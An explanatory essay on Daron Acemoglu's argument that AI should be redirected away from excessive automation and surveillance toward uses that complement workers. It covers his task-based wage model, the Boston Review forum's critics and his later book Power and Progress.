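# Daron Acemoglu's Redesigning AI: automation and surveillance, or AI that complements workers

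## What are the two futures in Acemoglu's essay, and why does he think the market will choose the worse one?

Boston Review's *Redesigning AI*, published in May 2021, is a book about the effects of artificial intelligence on work and democracy. It opens with a forum consisting of a lead essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu, ten responses, and his reply. The essay, "AI's Future Doesn't Have to Be Dystopian", argued that companies and researchers were steering AI toward excessive automation and surveillance. Acemoglu thought a different kind of AI was achievable, one that would create work for people and protect their freedom. Boston Review's editors wrote that he proposed to achieve it through government policy, a change in professional and industry norms, and democratic oversight.

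Acemoglu, a professor at MIT, has spent much of his career studying how institutions and technology determine who gains from economic growth. He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on institutions. His position has changed little since the forum. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) again argued for redirecting AI, using the term "pro-worker AI".

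The essay assumes that AI would probably not make people redundant and would not soon become superintelligent (far abler than people at nearly everything), but would make huge advances over the next two decades. The publisher's description in MIT ILP's *Redesigning AI* (2021) begins the same way. That year, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, criticized Acemoglu for dismissing the long-term risks of AI in a newspaper article. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu granted that the most capable models were a genuine advance. The assumption about redundancy matters because his hopeful future depends on people keeping an advantage in some kinds of work. If machines could do every new task as well and as cheaply as people, inventing new tasks would bring no one back to work.

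### The task model

The economics comes from Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks, each performed by labor or capital. Making a car takes welding, painting, inspection, ordering parts and answering complaints. When a robot takes over the welding, the factory needs fewer workers to make the same number of cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. The robot also makes the car cheaper, so people buy more cars or spend the savings on something else. Both raise demand for workers in the tasks that machines have not taken over. Wages can go up or down, depending on which effect is larger.

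New tasks, by contrast, raise the demand for labor, and in Acemoglu's account they are the main way technology does so. Somebody has to program the robots, maintain them, and design the more complicated cars that robots make possible. This work did not exist before, and people have the advantage in it, at least for a time.

The simplest version of the model has a compact formula for the wage:

wage = share of tasks that labor performs × output per worker

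Suppose labor performs 60 percent of tasks and automation takes over one percentage point of them. Labor's share falls to 59 percent, which on its own cuts the wage by about 1.7 percent. If the machines do those tasks at half the cost of labor, output per worker rises by only about 0.7 percent, so the wage still falls by roughly 1 percent. With the amount of capital fixed, the machines would have to cost less than about a fifth as much as the workers to keep wages from falling. Over time automation attracts new investment, which reduces the wage loss, but this arithmetic is why Acemoglu does not expect cost savings alone to offset it.

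He uses the model to reinterpret the last eighty years. In the decades after 1945, the US economy grew fast and most workers shared in the growth. Minimum wages and collective bargaining helped, but Acemoglu gives much of the credit to the kind of technology that firms adopted. Automation was already moving quickly, and new tasks kept up with it. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987 displacement reduced US labor demand by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent. Over the next thirty years, displacement accelerated to 0.70 percent a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35 percent. They inferred both figures from changes in labor's share of each industry's income, without observing the tasks directly, so anything else that moved that share, such as growing market power, could bias the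 estimates.

Inequality has also risen since about 1980. In *Tasks, Automation and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. They measured how much of each group's work in 1980 was in routine jobs in industries where automation later reduced labor's share of income. Groups with more of this work had much weaker wage growth through 2016. Task displacement accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in relative pay between the groups.

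The estimate held up after controls for imports, declining unions and market power, so it is serious evidence. But it leaves out pay differences within each group, and it concerns industrial robots, specialized machinery and older software. Applying it to AI requires assuming that AI will displace workers in the same way.

### Excessive automation and so-so automation

"Automation is not our enemy. Excessive automation is our enemy," Acemoglu told Social Science Space. Automation becomes excessive when a firm saves money by automating a task that people could do with fewer resources. Taxes can cause this, as the following example illustrates.

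A worker costs $16 an hour before tax and $20 after a 25 percent tax. A machine that does the same work costs $18 an hour before tax and $18.90 after a 5 percent tax. The firm buys the machine and saves $1.10 an hour. But the machine uses $18 worth of resources where the worker used $16, so society is $2 an hour worse off. The government collects 90 cents instead of $4. Of the $3.10 it loses, the firm keeps $1.10 and the other $2 covers the machine's higher pre-tax cost.

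These tax rates are close to real ones. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labor at somewhat over 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Acemoglu also pointed out in an MIT profile that firms pay more tax on workers than on their digital replacements. The example assumes that the worker's time would be worth $16 in another job. If the displaced worker finds only a worse job, or none, the loss is greater than $2.

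Taxes are only one source of the gap. In a column summarizing his paper *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu emphasized that many workers earn more than the least they would accept, because they can bargain or because employers pay extra to keep them motivated. Economists call the difference a rent. Automation saves the firm the cost of this rent, but society gains nothing from that saving because the rent is only a transfer from one person to another. A firm can therefore raise its profits by automating even where the machine adds nothing to total output, and taxing workers and machines equally would not solve the problem.

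The same figures illustrate what Acemoglu calls so-so automation. For the firm, the machine is only 5.5 percent cheaper than the worker. If both taxes were removed and the machine cost $15.50 an hour, automating would be efficient because it would save 50 cents of resources an hour, but the worker would still lose the job and the economy would gain hardly anything. A machine that cost $4 would displace the same worker but free $12 an hour to spend elsewhere, and some of that spending would create demand for other workers. So-so automation is therefore not always excessive, but it compensates displaced workers the least through growth.

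Call centers are his usual example. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he describes automated systems there that cost companies less than the people they replace but are not always more productive. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that automation in general raises productivity only if the machine is significantly cheaper or better, and that the cost of fitting it into a business can cancel out a small advantage. He can therefore blame automation for falling wages even in a period of weak productivity growth. The historian Aaron Benanav, responding in Boston Review, found that combination hard to believe.

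### Surveillance, manipulation and democracy

In the other half of the bad future, AI gives companies and governments new power to watch people, predict what they will do and influence them. *Harms of AI* explains how this can do harm, starting with shopping. A company that knows its customers well can charge each of them closer to the most they would pay. Its rivals then have less reason to compete for those customers and may raise their own prices.

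When people share data about themselves, they also reveal something about friends, relatives and others who resemble them. Acemoglu and his coauthors call this a data externality. A person whose acquaintances have already shared a great deal has little privacy left to protect, and will give up the rest for little in return. As a result, platforms can end up with more data than their users, taken together, would have wanted them to have, even when each user acts sensibly.

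Companies also use AI to manipulate people. In his column, Acemoglu cites Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised ads for baby products, and companies that estimate when people are most likely to buy on impulse. Social media platforms earn money from attention, so they show users whatever keeps them watching, and he thinks this has contributed to polarization and the spread of misinformation. Governments use AI too, including for facial recognition and new methods of censorship.

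The support for these claims is uneven. The pricing and privacy arguments are economic models, which show that a harm can happen but not how large it would be. Much of the argument about manipulation relies on examples. Acemoglu acknowledged in *Harms of AI* that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial, but argued that they were worth understanding before they occurred.

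Workplace monitoring connects surveillance to his argument about labor. Employers sometimes pay more than they have to so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking. Once software can track every keystroke or delivery, employers no longer need to pay extra. Profits rise and wages fall, but the monitoring itself costs money, so, as in the tax example, a technology that is profitable for the employer may leave society as a whole poorer.

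Acemoglu also worries that automation will weaken democracy, which may depend on labor and capital being able to check one another. Workers have influence partly because production stops without them, and automation reduces that influence. He told Fortune that shared prosperity was the "main promise" holding liberal democracy together. Surveillance and misinformation make it even harder for citizens to organize, and a weakened democracy is less able to pass laws that would change the direction of the technology. He repeated the warning in a lecture essay for UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, saying that the wrong direction now would make shared prosperity much harder to build later. This feedback loop is plausible, but he offers no estimate for it comparable to the one for wages, so a reader could accept all of his labor economics and still be unsure how much automation damages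 democracy.

### The redirected path

The better future uses similar technology for different purposes. In *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from the essay, Acemoglu begins with schools. Developers had mostly tried to automate parts of teaching, by automating grading or replacing lessons with online materials. AI could instead show a teacher during class which students are stuck and on what, so the teacher can adapt the material to each of them. This would be a new task, which hardly any teachers have time for now, so schools would have a reason to employ more of them.

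Health care could change in a similar way if nurses, technicians and doctors used AI to adapt treatment to patients in real time. For technical and blue-collar workers, Acemoglu suggests combining AI with augmented reality, which overlays information on what a person sees. Workers could then be more precise, work alongside robots and take on some of the design. He also expects that systems supplying the right technical information on demand would help people train for most occupations.

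A tool that lets one teacher grade twice as many essays makes that teacher more productive, but a school short of money may respond by employing fewer teachers. Acemoglu's classroom example is different because AI adds something that schools were not doing before. The essay shows that such uses are possible, but not that schools would pay for them.

For privacy, he points to methods that researchers had already developed. Differential privacy adds enough noise to statistics that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and secure multiparty computation lets several organizations calculate a joint result while keeping their own data hidden. He also mentions adversarial neural cryptography, in which neural networks learn to conceal messages from another network trained to read them. Companies could have built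 products around these techniques, but in 2021 the techniques were still marginal to commercial products and services.

Acemoglu (2023) drew the same contrast for a US Senate committee, between a "pro-human" direction that would serve workers and citizens and the "very different and worrying trajectory" AI was following.

### Why he does not trust the market

Acemoglu gives several arguments, some stronger than others, for why companies won't take the better path on their own. He is responding to an objection he expects from readers, that interference would reduce innovation and it would be wiser to let the market find the best technologies and then share the proceeds.

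Acemoglu starts with the slowdown in US productivity growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, so its growth is the usual gauge of technological improvement. By Acemoglu's figures, US TFP grew by close to 2 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only a little above 0.5 percent a year in the three decades before the essay, despite that period's many celebrated inventions. Over thirty years, growth of 2 percent a year raises output from the same inputs by about 81 percent, while growth of 0.5 percent raises it by about 16 percent.

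But slow growth has other possible explanations. The economist Robert Gordon, for instance, argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century were more important than anything since. If he is right, no policy on the direction of technology would have restored the old growth rate. Acemoglu concludes from the figures only that the case for the market's performance "isn't ironclad", and they are enough to support that.

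His more fundamental argument is about externalities. An inventor collects only part of the benefit of an invention, and Acemoglu thinks that part is especially small for technologies that create new tasks. Much of the gain goes to workers whose wages rise and to firms that later work out how to organize the new work and what to sell, none of whom pay the inventor. Automation is easier to charge for, because customers can see how much they will save on wages and will pay accordingly.

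The uncollected benefits show that the market picks the wrong kind of technology, rather than just too little of every kind, only if they are larger for new tasks than for automation. Acemoglu gives a good reason to expect this but no measurement. His arguments about taxes and worker rents are stronger, because both push firms toward automation in particular.

Market prices leave out some of the harm AI can do. Repressive governments pay well for facial recognition, and the people who lose their liberty have no part in the sale. Secure, well-paid jobs also give people a sense of fulfillment that firms don't consider when deciding whether to automate. The argument about surveillance is hard to dispute, since the harm may be exactly what the buyer wants. The argument about jobs depends on how much meaning people get from their work, which varies widely between jobs.

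Acemoglu also argues that when one approach to research is ahead, companies and researchers crowd into it, even if another would be more productive in the long run. Switching then becomes harder as skills and knowledge build up around the leading approach. In a Harvard summary of Acemoglu's views, Ditta calls this path dependence. In *Harms of AI*, the leading approach is statistical pattern recognition applied to very large datasets. Researchers' norms can reinforce its lead, because if the field admires systems that match human performance, talented people will build them whether or not they are the most useful.

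Herding and norms explain why a bad direction would persist, but a field could just as easily crowd into technologies that complement workers. Acemoglu needs his claims about taxes, rents and uncollected benefits to explain why the direction would be bad in the first place.

Two years earlier, as IZA reports, Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that they had found no definitive evidence that research money was going to the wrong kind of AI, but saw no compelling reason to expect the market to strike an efficient balance. In the 2021 essay, Acemoglu is more confident about where AI was heading, but his theory supports the earlier, more cautious statement. The market has several known biases, and the best understood of them favor automation, but their combined size is an empirical question.

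### Redistribution and the remedies

Acemoglu wants a better safety net, but he doesn't think society can let companies automate as they please and tax the winners to support everyone else. He calls shared prosperity based mainly on redistribution "a fantasy". He argues that taxes and transfers helped in the twentieth century, but that shared prosperity came mostly from good jobs. He also doubts that redistribution on such a scale could last, because people without meaningful employment may lose their social purpose and their part in democratic life, and the transfers need democratic support to be enacted and defended. The economist Daniel Susskind replied in Boston Review that redistribution might still work if only a sizeable minority were without jobs.

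Acemoglu's historical model is the Nordic countries, where unions and business associations agreed on wages for a whole industry. A company that became more productive did not have to pay higher wages than its competitors, so it kept the gain as profit and had a strong reason to invest. This led to high, fairly equal pay and plenty of good jobs.

The example fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his economics. A high fixed wage gives a firm a reason to make its workers more productive, but also a reason to replace them, which is how worker rents lead to excessive automation in *Harms of AI*. Which incentive is stronger depends on the technologies the firm can buy. This gives him another reason to put redirecting technology ahead of wage policy alone.

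Acemoglu's remedies are broad. He wants the government to take a larger role in research again, including by funding it, and to use taxes and regulation to encourage a more productive path for AI. He also wants AI developers to rethink what is worth building, and he wants democratic oversight of the outcome. He cites as a precedent the response to climate change, in which public support and changing attitudes helped move investment from fossil fuels to renewable energy. The comparison gives some reason to think governments can influence the direction of innovation, but it is less helpful for choosing projects. A solar panel is easy to tell from a coal plant, while the same AI system may assist workers in one company and replace them in another.

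In his column on *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu is more specific about regulation. He wants rules on data collection and on the use of AI to manipulate behavior. He thinks breaking up the large technology companies would not be enough, because their smaller successors might well adopt the same business models. He also proposes a "precautionary regulatory principle", under which governments would slow the adoption of AI wherever its damage would be hard to undo. His leading candidate is political communication, and he suggests that automation and workplace monitoring may also qualify. This goes beyond redirecting AI, since it would hold back some uses before anyone had shown they were harmful.

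## What did the forum's respondents dispute, and how did Acemoglu answer?

The ten responses to Acemoglu's essay came from economists, philosophers, AI researchers and labor advocates. Several agreed that AI needed a new direction, but they doubted that technology had caused workers' problems, that redirecting it would be enough, or that the people Acemoglu was counting on had the power to do it. Acemoglu closed the forum with a reply titled "It Is Not Too Late." The answers discussed below come from his lead essay, which had already addressed some of the objections, and from what he has said since about others.

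### Slow growth or automation

Aaron Benanav argued in Boston Review that Acemoglu blames technology for a problem that slow growth caused. If companies were replacing workers with machines on a large scale, fewer people would make the same quantity of goods, so output per hour would rise quickly. But growth in US manufacturing output per hour fell from 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 0.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2019.

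Benanav also noted that workers changed occupations unusually rarely in the 2010s, which would be odd if machines were pushing people out of good jobs and into bad ones. He added that South Korea, Germany and Japan use more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than the US, yet a larger share of their workers have manufacturing jobs.

His own explanation begins with the worldwide growth of industrial capacity after 1945. Competition reduced returns, firms invested less, and workers ended up in services, where productivity is low. A slower economy creates fewer jobs, so people get stuck in bad ones and have little bargaining power.

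So-so automation, which displaces workers while saving little money, seems to answer Benanav only in part, because it explains weak growth in total factor productivity (TFP) but not in output per worker. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day, and machines take over the work of 20 of them at almost the same cost. Total costs hardly change, so TFP hardly rises. But 80 people now make the 1,000 chairs, so output per worker rises 25 percent, from 10 chairs a day to 12.5. Self-checkout, which MIT News describes as a transfer of work to customers and wealth to shareholders, has a similar effect. Nobody records the customers' hours, so the store's sales per paid hour increase.

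So-so automation can therefore account for the slow TFP growth in Acemoglu's essay, but it makes Benanav's figure, slow growth in manufacturing output per hour, harder to explain. If displacement in factories had matched the 0.70 percent a year that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for the whole economy after 1987, it alone would have raised output per hour by about that much each year, slightly more than manufacturing achieved from all sources in the 2010s. Either automation in factories had slowed by then, as Benanav believes, or almost every other source of improvement had stopped contributing.

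But Benanav's comparison skips the years from 1973 to 2010. The changes in relative pay that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation happened between 1980 and 2016, so a slowdown near the end of that period reveals little about what caused those changes. Their explanation also doesn't depend on a sudden wave of robots. By their estimates, displacement exceeded new tasks by only 0.01 percent a year in the postwar decades and by 0.35 percent a year afterward. Over thirty years, the later gap lowers labor demand by about 10 percent. That is a lot for workers, but the effect in any one year is small enough to be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects productivity.

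The rest of Benanav's evidence is less decisive. Low job turnover fits both accounts, because a shortage of new tasks would also leave workers with few better jobs to move to. The experience of Germany or Japan doesn't show that robots preserve manufacturing jobs overall, because a country with competitive factories can take sales and jobs from factories abroad.

Benanav also doubted that public research would help, because it had produced the internet, touchscreens and GPS, which Uber then used to profit from people desperate for work. He preferred public investment that citizens help design and that serves social needs directly. The Uber example is a good argument against funding research and leaving the rest to companies, but Acemoglu also proposes taxes, regulation and democratic oversight, which could affect how companies use the results.

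Benanav's skepticism about AI's capabilities has aged badly. He called AI "fundamentally limited" and saw no sign that it would raise productivity in services. In August 2026, Acemoglu told Fortune that anyone who still thought of AI as a "stochastic parrot", a program that only recombines text it has seen, had their head in the sand. He praised AI's contributions to mathematical proofs and complained that part of the left refused to hear that it had any capabilities.

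The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group in Washington, also thinks technology has had very little to do with weak wages. It blames policies that increased employers' power over workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's wage estimate is evidence against this view, since it held up after they controlled for market power and the decline of unions.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson called his response "The Problem Is Wages, Not Jobs". The distinction matters less to Acemoglu's economics than it might seem, because in his simplest model everyone keeps working and automation harms workers by lowering their wages. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) later criticized the goal of imitating people, which has guided AI research since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like AI could bring soaring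 productivity and more leisure. But according to MIT Technology Review's summary of the essay, the obsession with imitating people too often leads to machines that replace them instead of helping them do new things.

He calls the emphasis on automation the "single biggest explanation" for the rise of billionaires while many Americans' real wages have fallen. This goes further than Acemoglu's evidence, which compares groups of workers and does not measure owners' wealth. But the two economists have similar views on the direction AI should take, since both want it to give people new things to do.

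### Preparing for less work

Daniel Susskind took up Acemoglu's comparison with climate change. Governments try to reduce emissions (mitigation) and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent (adaptation). Susskind objected in Boston Review that Acemoglu's plan for automation was all mitigation. Since Acemoglu had admitted that redirecting AI would be difficult "at the best of times", Susskind thought Acemoglu should also plan for failure.

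Susskind objected to the remark that prosperity based mainly on redistribution is a fantasy. Society would have to rely mainly on redistribution only if most people had no work, which Acemoglu did not expect. Susskind thought it more likely that a large minority, perhaps 15 or 20 percent, would have no work.

The two cases differ greatly in cost. Suppose every person without work received half of an average worker's pay. If 20 percent of the workforce had no work, as in Susskind's case, the other 80 percent would need to give up 12.5 percent of their pay, which is expensive but feasible. If 70 percent had no work, as in the case Acemoglu dismissed, the payments would exceed the remaining workers' total pay. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of capital, which would require a different kind of economy.

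Susskind's advice depends on whether people need paid work for a sense of purpose. If they do, he suggests the state might have to guarantee jobs. He points out that seven of the world's ten largest employers are already state institutions, and that governments employ many of the nurses, carers and social workers whose tasks are hardest to automate.

If people can find purpose outside work, the state could support some people who have no job and help them find other valuable things to do. Susskind cites figures showing that 53 percent of US workers were "not engaged" in their work and another 13 percent were "actively disengaged". In the UK, about 15 million people volunteered, roughly half the number of paid employees. These figures show that many jobs provide little purpose and that people find it elsewhere, but not that people would be happier without a job. Many of the volunteers presumably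 had one.

Acemoglu answered part of this in the lead essay. He supported a better safety net and worried mainly that people without jobs could not defend it politically. That is a reason not to give up on jobs, but Susskind wasn't proposing to give up on them. The essay has no plan for what to do if redirecting AI only partly succeeds.

Acemoglu's later forecasts make that case seem less urgent. In June 2026, Fortune reported his estimate that companies could profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. But he still worried about what would happen if he was wrong. He told Fortune that if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates couldn't find jobs, the precedents were revolutions. Preparing for failure therefore seems wise even if failure is unlikely.

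### Power over workers and over AI

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in Boston Review about visiting an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, where robots carried trays of goods to people for sorting. Some people, she wrote, would call this AI complementing human work. Amazon had plenty of jobs and had hired 500,000 people in a single year. But many of the workers Crawford met wore knee supports, elbow braces or wrist guards, and others skipped meals and bathroom breaks to keep up with their quotas.

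By Acemoglu's definition they might be right. The robots left tasks for people to do, and each person could handle more goods. But output per worker rises whether a tool makes the job easier or monitoring makes the worker move faster, and both have the same effect in the wage formula. In Acemoglu's model of workplace monitoring, the harm to workers is lower pay, whereas Crawford was describing pain and a loss of autonomy. She asked who would negotiate the terms of the collaborations he imagined, and whether teachers and factory workers could refuse them.

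Andrea Dehlendorf and Ryan Gerety, two labor advocates, described in Boston Review how Amazon enforces its quotas. A scanner directs a worker to each item and allows a few seconds to get there. Any delay counts as "time off task", and Amazon disciplines and eventually fires people who work too slowly. They reported that Amazon's injury rate was double the industry average and even higher in newer warehouses, where robots set a faster pace. This is consistent with what Crawford saw, but newer warehouses may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robots.

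Many of the same workers go home to neighborhoods under police surveillance. If they apply for public benefits, faulty software may flag them for fraud. Dehlendorf and Gerety argue that Black and brown workers bear most of this burden. They also say that Amazon used its tracking data during the pandemic to find reasons to discipline workers who complained about safety. This is a concrete example of Acemoglu's warning that surveillance would make it harder for people to organize.

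Dehlendorf and Gerety's account of Walmart shows that less automation isn't always better for workers. The company started using robots to check inventory in 2017 and later scaled them back, and some analysts suspected that people kept the task only because their low pay made them cheaper. Dehlendorf and Gerety therefore want stable schedules, access to full-time hours and rights for workers over the technology that employers use on them.

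Shakir Mohamed, William Isaac and Marie-Therese Png looked beyond the American workplace. In Boston Review, they traced the harms of AI to inequalities that colonialism left behind, and they distinguished three kinds:

- Algorithmic oppression is the use of automated systems in ways that unjustly favor one group over another, as facial recognition and predictive policing can. Susskind gives the example of a passport system in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it concluded that his eyes were closed.
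- Algorithmic exploitation affects the people who label the data that AI systems learn from, often in countries with weak labor laws.
- Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power and rights in a few hands. Their examples include moderation software that treats queer slang as toxic, and rules for AI that wealthy countries write for everyone.

Exploitation is the most awkward of these for Acemoglu. Labeling data is a new task in his sense, since the work did not exist before and people have had the advantage in it. It raises the demand for labor, but it can still be insecure and badly paid. He calls for good jobs in his essay, and his theory explains why new tasks raise wages in general, but it doesn't follow that a particular new task will be a good job. Mohamed, Isaac and Png also question whether productivity is the right measure of prosperity, and would include dignity, rights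 and community.

Rediet Abebe and Maximilian Kasy titled their response "The Means of Prediction". Kasy reused the phrase as the title of a 2025 book, where it refers to the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build AI. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, Kasy (2022) strongly agreed with Acemoglu that the direction of technology is a social decision. But Kasy analyzes AI as automated decision-making, whereas Acemoglu analyzes it as a way of producing things. The software uses data to find the action with the highest expected reward, and somebody has to define that reward.

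Software that schedules ten shop workers might choose between a $9,000-a-week schedule that keeps changing everyone's hours and a $9,300 one that keeps them steady. If the objective is to minimize payroll, the software picks the first. If the objective also counts unpredictable hours as a cost of $50 per worker, the first schedule costs $9,500 and the software picks the second. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so research into better algorithms would not have helped these workers.

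Kasy's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) argues that the important conflicts over AI are between different people, rather than between humans and machines. He wants those affected by an algorithm's decisions to have a say over them. Agreeing on the $50 would be hard, because workers would probably choose a higher number than the customers who end up paying it. A democratic process would have to settle such disputes for a huge number of systems.

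Acemoglu has since said more about power. In Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI’s Risks* (2021), he proposed making data more available to competing companies while protecting privacy. More competition might weaken the largest companies, but it would not give workers or the public a say over what the software optimizes. In a lecture summarized in Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* (2023), he said shared prosperity required the right institutions as well as technology that makes workers more productive.

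Acemoglu later told MIT that the AI industry was very powerful and "regulatory muscle is lacking", though he saw much wider agreement that workers "need to be at the table". These remarks come close to Crawford's position. She thought raising awareness among AI researchers, one of the remedies in his essay, would change little, because hundreds of them had already spoken out and others made the commercial decisions. She put more hope in collective movements like those that won the weekend and the eight-hour day.

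### Who would change the direction

Rob Reich's response was titled "The Frontier of AI Science Should Be in Universities", a goal that is more distant now than it was in 2021. Chesterman and Loy (2026) write that the center of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have privileged access to data, computing power and engineers. Higher pay in industry is part of the reason. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million more a year than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more.

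In *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), the leaders of Stanford HAI, a research institute, argued that universities could keep AI science open if they had enough computing power and staff. They said companies were becoming more secretive, citing Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some research papers. Their institute would benefit from more resources for universities, but the complaint about secrecy is well founded.

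However, open research does not necessarily produce AI that complements workers. The same article credits universities with pioneering deep learning, the method behind the statistical pattern recognition that Acemoglu thinks the field focuses on too heavily. Moving research back to universities would reduce the influence of profit, but it would also have to change what researchers admire in order to change what they build. This is why Acemoglu's essay puts so much weight on professional norms.

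Lama Nachman, an AI researcher at Intel, called her response "Beyond the Automation-Only Approach". The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes the alternative by distinguishing automation tools from collaboration tools. An automation tool, such as a dishwasher or an automatic transmission, works without supervision and replaces human expertise. A collaboration tool, such as a chain saw or a stethoscope, is useless without a person and increases what that person can do. Acemoglu applied a similar distinction to AI agents, telling MIT Technology Review that marketing them as replacements for people was "a losing proposition" and that developers should optimize them to improve human capabilities.

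Crawford's warehouse example shows that the distinction overlooks who makes the decisions. Amazon's robots also need people, but the workers follow a scanner's directions to their next location, whereas a doctor chooses where to put the stethoscope. Keeping people involved does little for them if the software makes all the decisions.

Molly Kinder, who, according to The Hamilton Project, studied essential workers during the pandemic, titled her response "The Pandemic Bolstered Support for Necessary Reforms". Acemoglu also wrote in his essay that the pandemic had made the need for a better safety net clearer. Annette Zimmermann's companion essay, "Stop Building Bad AI", is about the ethical case for not building certain kinds of AI at all, a more drastic option than redirecting AI.

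## What did Power and Progress add, and did its case for steering technology hold up?

In December 2021, seven months after the forum, Acemoglu, Kate Crawford (one of his critics there) and others published a Harvard report, *How AI Fails Us*. They objected to the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people, partly because it concentrated power in an engineering elite. They wanted researchers and funders to support tools that help people cooperate, and gave Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as examples. Acemoglu then made power the subject of *Power and Progress*, his 2023 book with Simon Johnson.

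The book covers a thousand years, from the lords who took medieval peasants' surplus crops to the companies developing AI. The essay made its case mainly from US data since 1945. Acemoglu and Johnson use the longer history to argue that ordinary people have never automatically shared in the gains from new technology.

### The productivity bandwagon

Acemoglu and Johnson call the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". On this view, more productive companies want to expand, so they compete for workers and bid up pay. But companies hire based on what one more worker would add, which can be very different from what their workers produce on average.

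Suppose ten weavers with hand looms make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add ten more. The owner then installs power looms that four attendants can run, and they make 200 pieces a week. Average output rises from 10 pieces per worker to 50. But a fifth attendant might add only two pieces, because four people can already watch all the looms, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Cheaper cloth may bring back some of the lost jobs, but not necessarily all. In slides for a 2022 lecture at UNU-WIDER, Acemoglu put automation first among the reasons the productivity bandwagon fails.

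In Britain, the spinning jenny and the water frame let fewer workers make more yarn. Yarn became cheaper, and demand grew for the weavers who turned it into cloth. Then factories mechanized weaving too. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, report that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The mills had little use for a weaver's skill and hired mainly indentured children and unmarried women, who worked for low pay in dangerous conditions.

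The economist David Ricardo saw some of the consequences as a member of a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think this probably helped change his mind about whether machinery was good for labor. They date widely shared prosperity to some time after about 1850. By then new industries offered more technical work, offices offered more clerical work, and the railways paid above-average wages. In the following decades British workers also gained legal unions, and a growing number gained the vote.

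The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review*, doubts that wages ever stopped rising with productivity. He cites estimates by the historian Nicholas Crafts that output per worker rose about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, and real wages about 12 percent. Profits grew as a share of national income up to 1860, mostly at the expense of landowners, while labor's share hardly changed. On these figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did.

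Crafts's estimates count against blaming machines for weak wages nationwide, but they are compatible with the ruin of the weavers, since a national average can rise a little while one trade collapses.

Smith also points out that China and Bangladesh industrialized with descendants of the same textile machines, and wages there rose quickly. This was probably partly because many of their garment workers came from farms and made clothes for export, so the machines brought them jobs instead of taking away their trade. This supports the book's claim that a technology has no fixed effect on workers, and it means that nobody can predict the effect from the machine alone.

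### Persuasion and countervailing power

*Redesigning AI* attributed the direction of AI to taxes, profits and researchers' norms. *Power and Progress* adds the power to persuade. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that technology leaders have convinced much of the world to innovate first and fix the problems later. They admit that luck helps an idea spread, but they think wealth, political office and connections determine who gets a hearing. The money and status people gain from one technology make them more persuasive about the next.

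Smith found the book's definition of power bewildering. The book says that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith replied that power, defined this way, explains every possible outcome and therefore explains nothing. He also objected to putting successful arguments in the same category as slavery.

In *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) answered that some people are predictably more influential than others, and that researchers can measure their advantages. His best example is a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended economics seminars, funded by right-wing foundations, at pleasant resorts. The seminars had lasting effects on the judges' decisions, and on those of other judges who worked with them.

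In a 2026 rejoinder, *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, Smith agreed that it was reasonable to worry about the influence the rich can buy. But he thought Americans had embraced the big technology companies because they liked the products, and that Steve Jobs needed only the iPhone to persuade them.

Farrell is right that power is a useful idea if it means the advantages people have before an argument begins. Smith is also right that a product's popularity needs no sinister explanation, but the iPhone is a poor guide to workplace technology, because employers buy monitoring apps to use on their workers rather than on themselves.

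Farrell also thought Smith had missed the book's concern with surveillance. He cited Amazon's Flex drivers, whose routes and dismissals depend largely on an algorithm, with little human review. Smith conceded that he had never thought systematically about surveillance, but said the book gave it only three pages and didn't discuss whether surveillance would weaken people politically. Smith overlooked the chapter "Democracy Breaks", which covers digital censorship and surveillance by governments as well as misinformation.

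The book's answer to concentrated power is what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called countervailing power, meaning unions, civic groups and governments strong enough to check those who control a technology. Acemoglu and Johnson also value disagreement because it makes it harder for one overconfident group to impose its vision on everyone.

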